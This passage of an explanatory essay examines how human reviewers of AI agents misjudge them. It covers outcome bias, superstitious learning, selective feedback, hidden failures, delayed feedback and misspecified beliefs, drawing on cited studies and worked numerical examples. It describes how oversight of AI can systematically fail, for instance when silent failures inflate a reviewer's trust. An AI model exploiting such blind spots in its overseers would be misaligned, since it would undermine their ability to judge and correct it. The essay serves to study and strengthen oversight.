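Most of these experiments measure single judgements. Participants rated one case or about a dozen separate ones, and none followed the same decision maker through a long series. The experiments establish that outcome bias exists, but not that it grows over time. The coaches' records cover many seasons and suggest that the bias can persist despite experience. None of the human judges in these studies was overseeing an AI.

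A simple model can show what the bias would do in a long series. Suppose a reviewer scores each decision as a weighted mix of how sound it was and how it turned out:

rating = (1 − w) × soundness + w × outcome

Soundness and outcome are each scored from 0 to 100, and w is the weight on the outcome. With w = 0.2, a sound change gets 100 if it succeeds and 80 if it fails, while an unsound change gets 20 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

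Luck in individual cases still averages out over a long series, but the average will be wrong. In the coding example, 70% of changes are sound and 90.5% succeed. The agent's average rating therefore settles at 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90.5, or about 74 instead of 70. With w = 0.5, it settles at about 80. More cases make the average steadier without bringing it closer to 70. A reviewer who mistakes that steadiness for accuracy will become more confident in the same error, which is a form of entrenchment.

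The bias can also reverse a ranking when the riskier of two methods succeeds more often. Suppose an agent can clean up customer records in two ways. The careful method stops if a record looks odd, so it finishes only 80% of jobs, and each stop costs somebody an hour. The risky method finishes 99% of jobs but corrupts the records in the other 1%, which takes 200 hours to repair. The careful method costs 0.2 hours per job on average and the risky one costs 2. Suppose the reviewer correctly sees that the careful method is sounder and scores the two 80 and 70 for soundness. Their average ratings are then:

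| Weight on outcome (w) | Careful method | Risky method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 75.8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 84.5 |

The risky method scores higher on average once the outcome gets slightly more than a third of the weight. More experience then makes the wrong ranking more likely. With w = 0.5, the risky method has the higher average in about 59% of cases after ten jobs of each kind, and in about 98% after 100. A reviewer who scored failures by how much harm they did would eventually get the ranking right, but more than a third of reviewers would see no disasters in 100 risky jobs.

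Lefgren and colleagues model the bias differently, as double counting. Their biased coach correctly revises a belief in light of the final score, then counts the win or loss again as if it were separate evidence. The same mistake could affect the reviewer who believes that 85% of the agent's changes are sound when 70% are. Without double counting, an average week divides the odds in favour of that belief by about 1.4. Suppose the reviewer also multiplies those odds by 1.01 after each success and divides them by 1.01 after each failure. An average week has 81 more successes than failures, so this double counting multiplies the odds by 1.01⁸¹, or about 2.2. The combined effect is that the odds in favour of the mistaken belief grow by a factor of about 1.6 a week. A very small outcome bias combined with noise can therefore sustain a mistaken belief in the long run, which noise alone could not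 do.

The result depends on the reviewer overcounting successes and failures equally. If the reviewer overcounted each success by 1% and each failure by 10%, the two errors would roughly cancel, and a reviewer who reacted even more strongly to failures would trust the agent too little. The card experiment gives a hint about how people weigh the two, because Baron and Hershey measured trust before and after the results. Of the 56 students who saw two wins, 18 became more trusting, and of the 55 who saw two losses, 20 became less trusting. These shifts are close to symmetrical, but wins and losses were about equally likely in that game, and a rare failure after weeks of successes may make a stronger impression.

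## Mistaking luck for cause

Overseers use outcomes to judge their own methods as well as the AI. Suppose a reviewer always asks a coding agent to restate the task before it starts, and most of its runs succeed. The reviewer may conclude that restating the task helps. If it doesn't, this is superstitious learning, which means coming to believe wrongly that an action causes success. It differs from outcome bias, which is giving too much weight to a lucky result.

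### From pigeons to companies

The idea goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes an experiment with eight hungry pigeons. A clock delivered food at regular intervals whatever the birds did, yet six of them developed clear habits. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner.

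Skinner thought that when food arrives, a bird starts to do whatever it happened to be doing more often, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. If outcomes affected overseers in the same way, a habit would start by chance and become more entrenched with each success. Such habits can also be slow to disappear. After the food stopped, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it more or less gave up.

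Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure with four pigeons and recorded what they did in each second between meals. All four ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening. On Skinner's account, the act that most often coincided with food should have grown stronger. In three birds, that act was at first holding the head in the opening, but pecking abruptly replaced it. Pigeons peck at food, so the birds seem to have been anticipating a meal rather than repeating whatever had come before the last one. Turning and wing-flapping mostly happened soon after a meal, so food rarely followed them directly.

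Skinner stood by his observation in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he had repeated it many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. But if coincidence doesn't explain the pigeons' rituals, we can learn little from them about how people acquire superstitions.

The concept spread to research on people anyway. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, applied it to organisations that feel strongly that they are learning but are wrong about how their actions and outcomes are connected. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of US bank mergers, found that mergers performed worse when managers thought their earlier acquisitions had been more successful, and that this relationship grew stronger with experience. This looks like entrenchment, although managers who feel successful may also attempt harder mergers. Mergers are rare and difficult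 to evaluate, so they resemble the decision to adopt a new AI system more than the daily approval of its work.

### What would have happened anyway

To find out whether an action helps, one has to compare what happens with it and without it. The usual measure is called contingency:

contingency = success rate with the action − success rate without it

Suppose the reviewer performs the restating ritual before 80 of 100 runs, and that 90% of runs succeed either way.

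| | Succeed | Fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the ritual | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Without the ritual | 18 | 2 | 90% |

The success rate is 90% with or without the ritual, so the contingency is 90% − 90% = 0 and the ritual has no effect. But the reviewer has seen the ritual followed by success 72 times. This is the most common combination in the table, and the reviewer would also expect to see it if the ritual worked.

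The evidence against the ritual depends on only 20 runs without it, and one more failure among them would make the ritual appear to add five points. A reviewer who trusts a useless precaution tends to use it more often, which leaves fewer runs for comparison and makes it harder to discover that it is useless. If the reviewer uses the ritual in half of 100 runs, chance typically moves the measured effect by about 6 points. That rises to 7.5 points if they use it in 80 runs and 14 points if they use it in 95. A reviewer who uses it every time has no runs to compare it with.

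### Causal illusions

Psychologists study this mistake with invented patients. Participants usually read 40 or 50 records one at a time, each showing whether a patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. The same proportion recovers with the drug as without it. Participants then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer is 0.

*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews 20 years of the group's work on such tasks. People believe in the drug more when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do, and more when 75% take it than when 25% do. Frequent recovery and frequent use are especially misleading together because they produce the most patients who take the drug and happen to recover. In one experiment with both at 75%, 3% of participants gave the correct rating of 0, and 87% gave 50 or more.

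Overseeing a competent AI meets both conditions, since most runs succeed and reviewers tend to repeat their precautions. If these findings carry over, useless precautions will seem more effective as agents improve. They may not carry over, because the experiments didn't involve AI and participants may have expected a drug to work.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard theory of learning, predicts that more experience will cure the illusion. In this model, each surprise changes the strength of an association. Recoveries without the drug strengthen the association between recovery and the general situation, until the drug no longer adds to the expectation of recovery.

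*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) tested this with 150 psychology students. The students predicted whether each patient would recover and then learned whether the patient had. Half rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. The two groups gave about the same rating, with an average of 55 after 288 patients.

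The extra cases improved the students' case-by-case predictions but didn't correct their belief about the drug. For patients without the drug, the first group predicted recovery 50% of the time during its first 48 cases. The second group predicted it 73% of the time during its last 48, close to the true rate of 75%. But when the researchers asked the second group how many of 100 new patients would recover, the average answers were 72 with the drug and 58 without it.

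The bias therefore persisted. Barberia and colleagues didn't ask how sure the students were of their ratings, so the students may have become more confident in them.

Being asked repeatedly did help. The group that gave its first rating after 48 patients went on to see 288, and after every 48 it rated the drug and estimated both recovery rates. Its final rating was 44, compared with 55 in the group that answered only once. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to patients who recovered without the drug. This may also explain why two earlier studies of a related illusion disagreed. The illusion faded when researchers asked for judgements every few trials and persisted when they asked only at the end.

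People differ widely around this average. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, showed 300 UK adults three rounds of 48 patients and asked them to rate the drug after each round. When participants were grouped statistically by how their ratings changed, 77% kept a stable illusion and 23% gradually reduced theirs. The second group's ratings depended much more on how often they thought patients recovered without the drug. In a fourth round, participants chose which patients got the drug. Those with a stable illusion gave it to 71% of patients, and the others gave it to 40%.

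Letting people choose when to act may strengthen the illusion, because their choices determine what they see. Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, argue that prior beliefs contribute to the illusion partly by changing how often people act. In two experiments by Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, participants chose when to give the drug and tended to give it more often as they went along. The illusion was, if anything, stronger after 100 patients than after 50. This difference is the closest these studies come to showing entrenchment, but it comes from comparing separate experiments.

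### Ignoring weak evidence

A superstition can also survive because the evidence for it is more striking than the evidence against it. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, gives the example of nurses who believe that a full moon brings more births. A busy night under a full moon is more memorable than a busy night without one. In Compte's model, people keep a rough mental tally and leave out evidence that seems too weak to count. This is sensible for most questions, but it misleads them when one side has rare, strong evidence and the other has common, weak evidence.

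Suppose a reviewer suspects that a coding agent's changes fail 20% of the time on Fridays and 10% on other days, when in fact the day makes no difference. Of 20 Friday changes, two fail and 18 succeed. Under Bayes' rule, each failure doubles the odds that the suspicion is right, and each success divides them by 1.125. The two failures multiply the odds by 4 and the 18 successes divide them by about 8, so the odds end up at about half their starting value. If the reviewer dismissed each success as too weak to matter, the odds would instead quadruple.

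Compte concludes that judging evidence in large batches probably reduces the bias. Here, a reviewer who looked at all 20 changes together would see a 10% failure rate, the same as on any other day.

### Confidence with nothing to learn

In the stock-market task described earlier, Fischhoff and Slovic found that people were overconfident whether or not they had seen how other stocks turned out. Their other experiments also show that such confidence depends little on outcomes. In one, people used 26 facts about each horse to pick the winner from the first three finishers in a race, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time. People who had first studied ten races with the winners marked were right 42% of the time and 60% confident, while those who had studied the same races without the winners were right 39% of the time and 65% confident.

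In another experiment, the researchers generated election results at random and asked people to predict the next winner from the voting records of several districts. People had an even chance of being right, but the median odds they gave themselves ranged from 2:1 to 5:1, depending on the group. These odds did not differ consistently between people who had seen who won the earlier elections and people who hadn't.

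Warnings had only a small effect. Researchers asked 76 people to distinguish European children's drawings from Asian children's, after telling them that the task might be impossible and that they could answer "50%" every time. Their average confidence was 63%, about five points lower than an earlier group's, and only six people answered "50%" every time.

Even people who had no study period were about as confident as the rest. The researchers suggest that being able to think of a rule is enough to make people believe in it. An overseer might likewise feel able to spot an AI's mistakes before seeing any results. The researchers add that everyday feedback may do little to change such confidence because it tends to be ambiguous, late and spread out over time.

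### Credit for the wrong decision

Delayed feedback can also mislead overseers, because they may have changed methods by the time an outcome arrives. Suppose a reviewer alternates weekly between careful and quick reviews. A week of careful reviews leads to 5 failures and a week of quick ones to 15, but the failures appear a week later. The reviewer blames them on the method in use when they appear, so careful reviews seem to cause more failures than quick ones.

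| Weeks before each switch | Failures seen per careful week | Failures seen per quick week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 14 |

A reviewer who switches methods every week sees the true pattern exactly reversed, so careful review seems to triple the number of failures. One who switches every two weeks sees no difference between the methods. With ten weeks between switches, the delay hardly matters, because failures are usually blamed on the method that caused them.

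Li and Pei (2020) analyse this error mathematically in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*. Their decision maker applies Bayes' rule correctly and initially considers the truth possible, but is wrong about how long actions take to have an effect. If this person settles on one action, it must be the best one, because repeating an action for long enough reveals its real results. A reviewer who tried to give up careful review for good would soon see 15 failures every week and reconsider.

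The person may never settle on one action, because each switch produces misleading evidence that can prompt another switch. Li and Pei prove that in some situations the person will almost never choose the best action, however long the process continues. If the same person assumed the correct delay, they would eventually choose the best action every time. The proof doesn't show how common such situations are.

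An experiment with AI advisers suggests that, after a failure, people change decisions that didn't cause it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between attack and defence over up to seven minutes. One AI agent advised on attack and another on defence, and players could follow or override either. The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence agent favoured sending them early and all at once.

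After bad rounds, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, while many kept the same approach to defence. After good rounds, they mostly kept the same attack timing. People commonly change their choices after a loss and repeat them after a win, a pattern also found among obstetricians choosing between delivery methods. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions, and which agent's advice, had caused the failure.

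The sample is small, and Parakh and Feigh inferred this misjudgement from what players did. A player who held back an attack to keep aircraft in reserve may have known that the defence was the problem. The experiment also can't show that delayed feedback caused the misjudgement, because it had no comparison group with immediate feedback and players could see a running score. It is still closer to AI oversight than the drug experiments, because players had to decide when to rely on an AI.

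### False notes in an AI's memory

AI systems that learn from experience can make similar mistakes. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 AI agents that each spent 30 hours exploring a simulated island. The software erased each agent's working context every hour, so the agents carried knowledge forward only in text files they wrote.

The researchers then gave the same four tasks to the experienced agents and to 13 fresh agents that were identical except for their empty memories. The experienced agents generally did better. For example, they got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh agents. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any fresh agent.

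False notes may be the reason. One of the weakest tower-building agents had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Another agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried again from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the island's highest point.

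These results don't apply directly to human overseers, whose memories don't work like text files. In both cases, though, a false belief about what works can discourage the attempt that would disprove it.

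## Seeing outcomes only for the decisions that were approved

A reviewer who blocks a change never finds out whether it would have worked. Psychologists call this selective feedback, meaning that people see outcomes for only some decisions, typically those they approved. An employer doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a police officer who lets a suspect walk on doesn't learn what a search would have found. Researchers who train software on past decisions face the same gap. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, lending and content moderation.

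The earlier calculations assumed that every change went live. Without that assumption, noisy outcomes can create biases that would otherwise average out.

### Two cells out of four

In a 1978 article, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people seldom doubt their own judgement, even though research on clinical judgement had found that some experts' predictions were no better than chance. They attributed this confidence in large part to selective feedback.

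Suppose the reviewer in the coding example approves 60 of the week's 70 sound changes and 15 of its 30 unsound ones. The 100 changes then fall into four cells:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Rejected | 21.5 | 3.5 | 25 |

The reviewer sees only the top row, where 92% of changes succeed, and can't tell whether that reflects good judgement without the bottom row, where 86% would also have succeeded. The reviewer's judgement accounts for the six-point difference. If the reviewer had approved changes by tossing a coin, there would be no difference between the rows, but 90.5% of approvals would still succeed.

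| Reviewer | Approved changes that succeed (seen) | Rejected changes that would have succeeded (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves at random | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Catches half the unsound changes | 92% | 86% |
| Never makes a mistake | 95% | 80% |

A reviewer's skill makes little difference to the success rate of approved changes, which is the only rate the reviewer sees. By the formula used earlier for comparing success rates, it would take about 2,100 approvals to tell the skilled reviewer's 92% from the coin-tosser's 90.5%, or more than six months at 75 approvals a week. The reviewer would also have to know what share of the agent's changes were sound, because if it were 80% instead of 70%, the coin-tosser would also see 92% succeed.

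In a later summary of their argument, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) list several features of a task that can produce good results "in spite of, rather than because of" good judgement. One is the base rate, the share of cases that would succeed anyway, which is very high in the coding example. Another is the selection ratio, the share of cases that a person approves. A reviewer who approved only 20 trivial changes a week, all of them sound, would see the same 95% success rate as a perfect reviewer, despite blocking 50 sound changes.

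People can also bring about the success they predicted. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. If better service earns better tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can spot generous tippers. The same can happen when a reviewer approves changes and then tests and repairs the ones they like best.

The waiter could test his predictions by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. That would cost him money if his predictions were right. A reviewer could similarly audit a random sample of rejected changes, though this also has a downside. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this dilemma would necessarily choose to learn.

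Their formal model combined these features with different levels of skill. Under a wide range of conditions, people in the model could acquire and keep unjustified confidence in poor judgement. This would be entrenchment, but a model can only show that it is possible. How often it happens depends on how people interpret the successes they see.

### Why distrust lasts longer than trust

Selective feedback has a different effect on beliefs about the AI. It corrects too much trust more readily than too little, because reviewers who trust an agent less approve less of its work and so see fewer of the outcomes that could show they were wrong.

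Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Bad luck at the start can produce this effect even without prejudice or faulty reasoning. Suppose an agent's changes to a database fail 9.5% of the time, and 100 reviewers each let it make five changes. Those who see two or more failures stop using it for such work, and the rest continue.

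About 61 of the reviewers see no failures in the first five changes. They may think the agent is infallible, but they keep using it and soon learn otherwise. About 32 see one failure, which suggests a failure rate of 20%, but they also keep using the agent and discover that the rate is lower. The remaining seven see at least two failures, so they estimate a rate of 40% or more. They never approve another database change, so they see no further outcomes that could correct their estimates.

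In the long run, 93 reviewers have roughly the right estimate, and seven think the agent fails over four times as often as it actually does. None still trusts it too much. The average estimate across all 100 is about 12%, even though each reviewer only counted what they saw.

Denrell and March point out that slower learning weakens the effect. If the reviewers waited for 20 changes before deciding whether to give up on an agent with a 40% failure rate, fewer than one in 1,000 would wrongly give up on it. But slower learning also makes people persist longer with bad options. With an agent that failed half the time, each reviewer would see about ten failures before deciding, instead of two or three.

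Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that sampling less after a bad start is enough to produce the bias, so it can appear even if a reviewer doesn't give up entirely. In his illustration, results vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner sees two results, takes ten more if their average is above 0 or one more if it is not, and then averages all the results. Over many repetitions, these final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below 0.

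The cause is dilution. If the first two results average +1, their total of 2 is spread over 12 results, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, their total of −2 is spread over only three results, and the expected final average is −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad ones leave a deeper mark. When 0 is the dividing line, Denrell's formula for the average error is:

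average error = −σ × √k × (h − l) ÷ [√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)]

Here k is the number of results in the first batch, h and l are the numbers of further results taken after a good and a bad start, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of noise. If the learner takes the same number either way, h − l is zero and so is the bias. Otherwise, doubling the noise doubles the bias. So noise does push beliefs in one direction when the number of further results a person sees depends on early luck.

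Denrell also considers learners who follow Bayes' rule and so allow properly for small samples. Their beliefs are right on average, but in the standard case of bell-shaped distributions, most of them still end up with estimates below the average, balanced by a minority whose estimates are well above it. The bias disappears as results accumulate, so it should matter most for new agents, rare tasks and reviewers who have stopped looking.

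### Evidence from hiring and gambling

Hiring is the closest parallel outside AI, because employers learn mostly about the people they hire. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, models employers who are unsure how productive one group of workers is. Employers who have a good experience with the group hire more of its members and so form a more accurate view, while those who have a bad experience hire fewer and don't correct their mistaken view. An experimental labour market supported the model's main predictions.

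*Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) examined the records of a large US retailer. Managers who had bad early experiences hiring Black workers went on to hire substantially fewer of them, and the decline lasted. This is evidence that the effects of early bad outcomes can persist even in experienced people with real responsibilities. The effect may be weaker in people who oversee AI, because managers can bring racial prejudices to the job that make a bad experience count for more, and a reviewer has no such history with a coding agent.

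People also get one-sided feedback when they decide whom to trust. Fetchenhauer explains in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* that people find out when they have trusted the wrong person, but seldom discover that somebody they distrusted would have been honest. In simple trust games, participants consistently underestimate how many of the others are trustworthy.

Showing people every outcome should fix the problem if missing outcomes are its only cause. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, tested this with 525 people who made 100 choices between two buttons. One button always paid 250 points, and the other paid either 500 or nothing. Some participants saw only the result of the button they pressed, while others saw the results of both.

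When the risky button's chance of paying out stayed at 50%, people pressed it 38% of the time if they saw only the result of the button they chose, and 44% if they saw the results of both buttons. That fits the hot stove effect, but the difference is small.

In another version, the risky button's chance of paying out rose steadily from 1% to 100%, making it the better choice halfway through. People stuck with the safe button long after that point, even when they could see what the risky one was paying. Similarly, when an agent improves with each version, a reviewer who dismissed an early version may be slow to reconsider, even when they can see the new version's results.

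### When failures are silent

The hot stove effect depends on people noticing failures. Many software failures go unnoticed for months or are never found. For example, a change may leak customers' data or slightly corrupt a set of accounts. People who trust the AI too much then don't get the feedback that would have reduced their trust.

Suppose the reviewer notices only one failure in five and counts the rest as successes. About six of the 75 approved changes fail each week, but the reviewer notices roughly one. The apparent success rate is over 98%, higher than a perfect reviewer would achieve if every failure were visible.

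This also affects beliefs about the agent. For the reviewer who wrongly believed that 85% of the agent's changes were sound, an average week with every outcome visible divided the odds in favour of that belief by about 1.4. If only one failure in five were visible, the same week would multiply those odds by more than six. Missing one failure in eight would cancel the correction, and missing any more would strengthen the mistaken belief. A reviewer who knew how many failures were hidden could allow for them, but hidden failures are hard to count.

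Reports that include only successes have a similar effect. A manager who knows an agent only through suppliers' case studies and colleagues' boasts will hear only about successes, however often the agent fails. These stories also reach people who have stopped using the agent, so they challenge people's distrust, whether or not it was justified, but not their trust.

In Denrell's formula, the bias also reverses if the learner collects more results after a bad start than after a good one. An overseer who examines an agent closely when it begins badly, but stops following up when it begins well, will tend to form too favourable a view of it. Selective feedback can therefore favour either trust or distrust, depending on which belief stops people from seeing the evidence against it.

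### Filling in the missing outcomes

These arguments treat an unseen outcome as a blank. Experiments suggest that people fill in the blanks, and that this sometimes does little harm.

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found that selective feedback did not impair performance. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes the study's design. Sixty-four people used four cues, such as the number of staff, to judge whether companies would make a profit, and half of the companies did. One group made 120 judgements and learned the outcome of each. The other group made 240 but learned the outcome only for companies they had selected, so a person who selected half the companies would have seen about as many outcomes as someone in the first group.

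Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The group with full feedback selected 52% of them, close to the true share of profitable companies, while the group with selective feedback selected only 33%. Being stricter doesn't necessarily lower performance, because it leads to more wrong rejections but fewer wrong selections. For an overseer, however, the two errors are seldom equally harmful.

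Elwin and colleagues' explanation is that when people don't see an outcome, they store the one they expected. Somebody who rejects a company expects it to lose money, and remembers it much as if it had. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three further experiments that support this idea. In them, people's later judgements fitted a model that replaced each missing outcome with the one they had considered most likely.

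Ghaffarzadegan simulated how seeing outcomes only for approved cases would affect a person's standard for approval. The simulated person approves any case that looks promising enough. A wrong approval raises the standard and a wrong rejection lowers it, so with full feedback it settles at the right level. If the person sees no outcomes for rejected cases and counts every rejection as correct, nothing lowers the standard, and it rises until wrong approvals stop appearing. The simulation reproduced the low selection rate in the experiment only when the simulated people were too confident in their rejections.

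A standard that keeps rising would be a clear case of entrenchment. But Ghaffarzadegan had only the participants' final selection rates, so the experiment can't confirm that their standards kept rising or that they became more confident in them.

*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) tested conditions in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases deserved approval. People with full feedback performed best, but the difference was small after 300 trials. In the 50% and 80% conditions, people with selective feedback approved fewer cases than people with full feedback. In the 20% condition, they reached about the same approval rate, but more slowly. Reviewing a competent coding agent's work is closest to the 80% condition, where selective feedback made people too strict.

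The results were worse when people started out with a false belief. In two recruitment experiments that Elwin describes in *Living and Learning* (2012), participants chose which job applicants to hire and saw outcomes only for those they hired. When the goal was to perform well, they hired few applicants, chose them based on their mistaken beliefs, and kept those beliefs. When the goal was to learn, they hired more applicants and corrected their beliefs. Participants didn't account for how their own choices had determined which outcomes they saw, and those who hired fewer applicants also came to believe that fewer were suitable.

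### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments are easier to reconcile if the outcomes people imagine for the options they rejected are only as accurate as their expectations. In the company task, people could learn from useful cues what a profitable company looked like. Most of their rejections were probably right, so most of the outcomes they imagined were too. In the recruitment task, people began with a false idea of who was suitable and imagined outcomes that matched it.

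How many cases people approve also matters. The recruiters who hired more applicants saw enough counterexamples to change their minds, even though nobody told them about the applicants they had rejected.

The studies also measured different things. Someone can make about as many correct decisions as before while becoming too strict and too pessimistic about the cases they reject. In the coding example, a reviewer who assumed that all 25 rejected changes would have failed would conclude that the agent succeeds on 69 of 100 changes, when the true rate is 90.5%. A reviewer who judged by the approved changes alone would estimate 92%, which is almost right.

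If this is correct, selective feedback should distort a reviewer's view of the agent only slightly when they approve most of its work and can see its failures. The risk is greater for a reviewer who has restricted an agent to a few tasks after a bad start, because they resemble the cautious recruiters. Neither reviewer can tell from the outcomes of approved work alone how much their own judgement contributes.

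### Selective feedback with AI

Hardly anyone has tested this with people who oversee AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, and only six of those studies gave participants any outcome feedback.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain part of the mechanism. The researchers gave 240 people ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and pictures, in varying order. For each one, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was 30% accurate on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw both the AI's answer and the correct one after every question, whatever they had chosen, so their feedback was not selective.

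Participants updated their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. The more accurate they thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer. They also carried their opinion from one task to the next. Someone who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

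Outside the laboratory, people who answer a question themselves often don't find out what the AI would have said. People with a low opinion of the AI would then use it less and so see less evidence about it. Because of the carry-over between kinds of work, a reviewer who saw an agent fail at one kind might never let it try another that it does well. Biswas and colleagues did not test this, because they showed participants every result.

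An AI system can also limit what its user learns by choosing what to show. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) gives the example of an AI that always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures. A doctor who follows it never sees how well oxygen levels predict illness, so gives them the wrong weight when they matter later. The paper proves that an AI that doesn't vary its recommendations enough can lead to arbitrarily worse decisions than one that varies them at first. The proof concerns an idealised doctor, but even someone who approved everything the AI proposed would be limited in this way.

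## Wrong assumptions that feedback does not dislodge

Even a reviewer who sees every outcome can draw the wrong conclusion from them. The earlier calculations assumed that the reviewer knew how often sound and unsound changes succeed (95% and 80% of the time). Suppose instead that the reviewer is certain that unsound changes succeed only 60% of the time. If every change goes live, 90.5% succeed, and the reviewer works backwards to the share of changes, s, that must be sound:

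0.95 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s) = 0.905, so s ≈ 87%

The true share is 70%. More outcomes entrench the error rather than correct it, because they only measure the 90.5% more precisely. After 1,000 outcomes the reviewer would estimate 87%, give or take 5 points, and after 10,000 the margin would be less than 2 points. The reviewer sees no sign of the error, because changes succeed exactly as often as expected.

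Economists say people have a misspecified model when their assumptions exclude the true explanation, so they fit the evidence to a wrong one. A reviewer who misjudges how long failures take to appear, and so blames them on the wrong week, has a misspecified model.

### Beliefs that fit their own evidence

In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo described a state in which this kind of learning can settle, which they called a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, explains that people in this equilibrium do what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting evidence at least as well as any other belief they are willing to consider.

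The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For successes and failures, it is

divergence = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

where p is the true success rate and q is the rate that the belief predicts. It is zero when the two are equal, as they are for the reviewer who settles on 87%. But the best available fit can also be poor. If the reviewer were certain that unsound changes succeed 92% of the time, no mixture of sound and unsound changes could produce a success rate of 90.5%. The closest fit would be that every single change is unsound. This reviewer would at least have a clue that something was wrong, because changes would keep succeeding slightly less often than predicted.

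In the cases so far, the reviewer's beliefs did not affect the evidence. But when people act on a wrong belief, their actions can produce results that seem to support it, and the error can grow.

### Blaming the AI

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how this can happen to people who overrate their own ability. One of their formulas can describe a reviewer who decides how much latitude to give an AI, meaning how much it may do without approval:

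result = reviewer's skill + AI quality − (latitude − AI quality)²

The last term penalizes giving the AI the wrong amount of latitude. Too much lets a poor AI do damage and too little wastes a good one, so the best latitude equals the AI's quality. Individual results also vary by chance, but suppose the reviewer keeps each level of latitude long enough for these variations to average out.

Let the reviewer's skill be 0.5 and the AI's quality 0.8. The reviewer is certain that their own skill is 0.7, which overrates it by 0.2, but starts with the right view of the AI and gives it the ideal latitude of 0.8. They expect an average result of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 and get 1.3. Since they don't question their own skill, they conclude that the AI must be worse than they thought. The quality that would explain a result of 1.3 solves

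0.7 + quality − (0.8 − quality)² = 1.3

which gives about 0.63. The reviewer now underestimates the AI by 0.17 and cuts its latitude to 0.63. They expect a result of 1.33, but the AI now has too little latitude and the result is 1.27. That looks like further evidence against the AI, so the reviewer lowers their opinion of it again.

| Latitude given | Average result | Quality that seems to explain it | Underestimate |
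|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 1.300 | 0.629 | 0.171 |
| 0.629 | 1.271 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| 0.574 | 1.249 | 0.549 | 0.251 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.524 | 1.224 | 0.524 | 0.276 |

The process stops when the reviewer gets the result they expect. If u is the underestimate, the actual result is 1.3 − u² and the expected one is 1.5 − u. These are equal when

u = 0.2 + u², so u = (1 − √0.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.276

Heidhues and colleagues call this learning self-defeating because acting on what the reviewer learned made their belief less accurate and their results worse. If the reviewer could never have changed the AI's latitude, their belief would have settled at an underestimate of 0.171.

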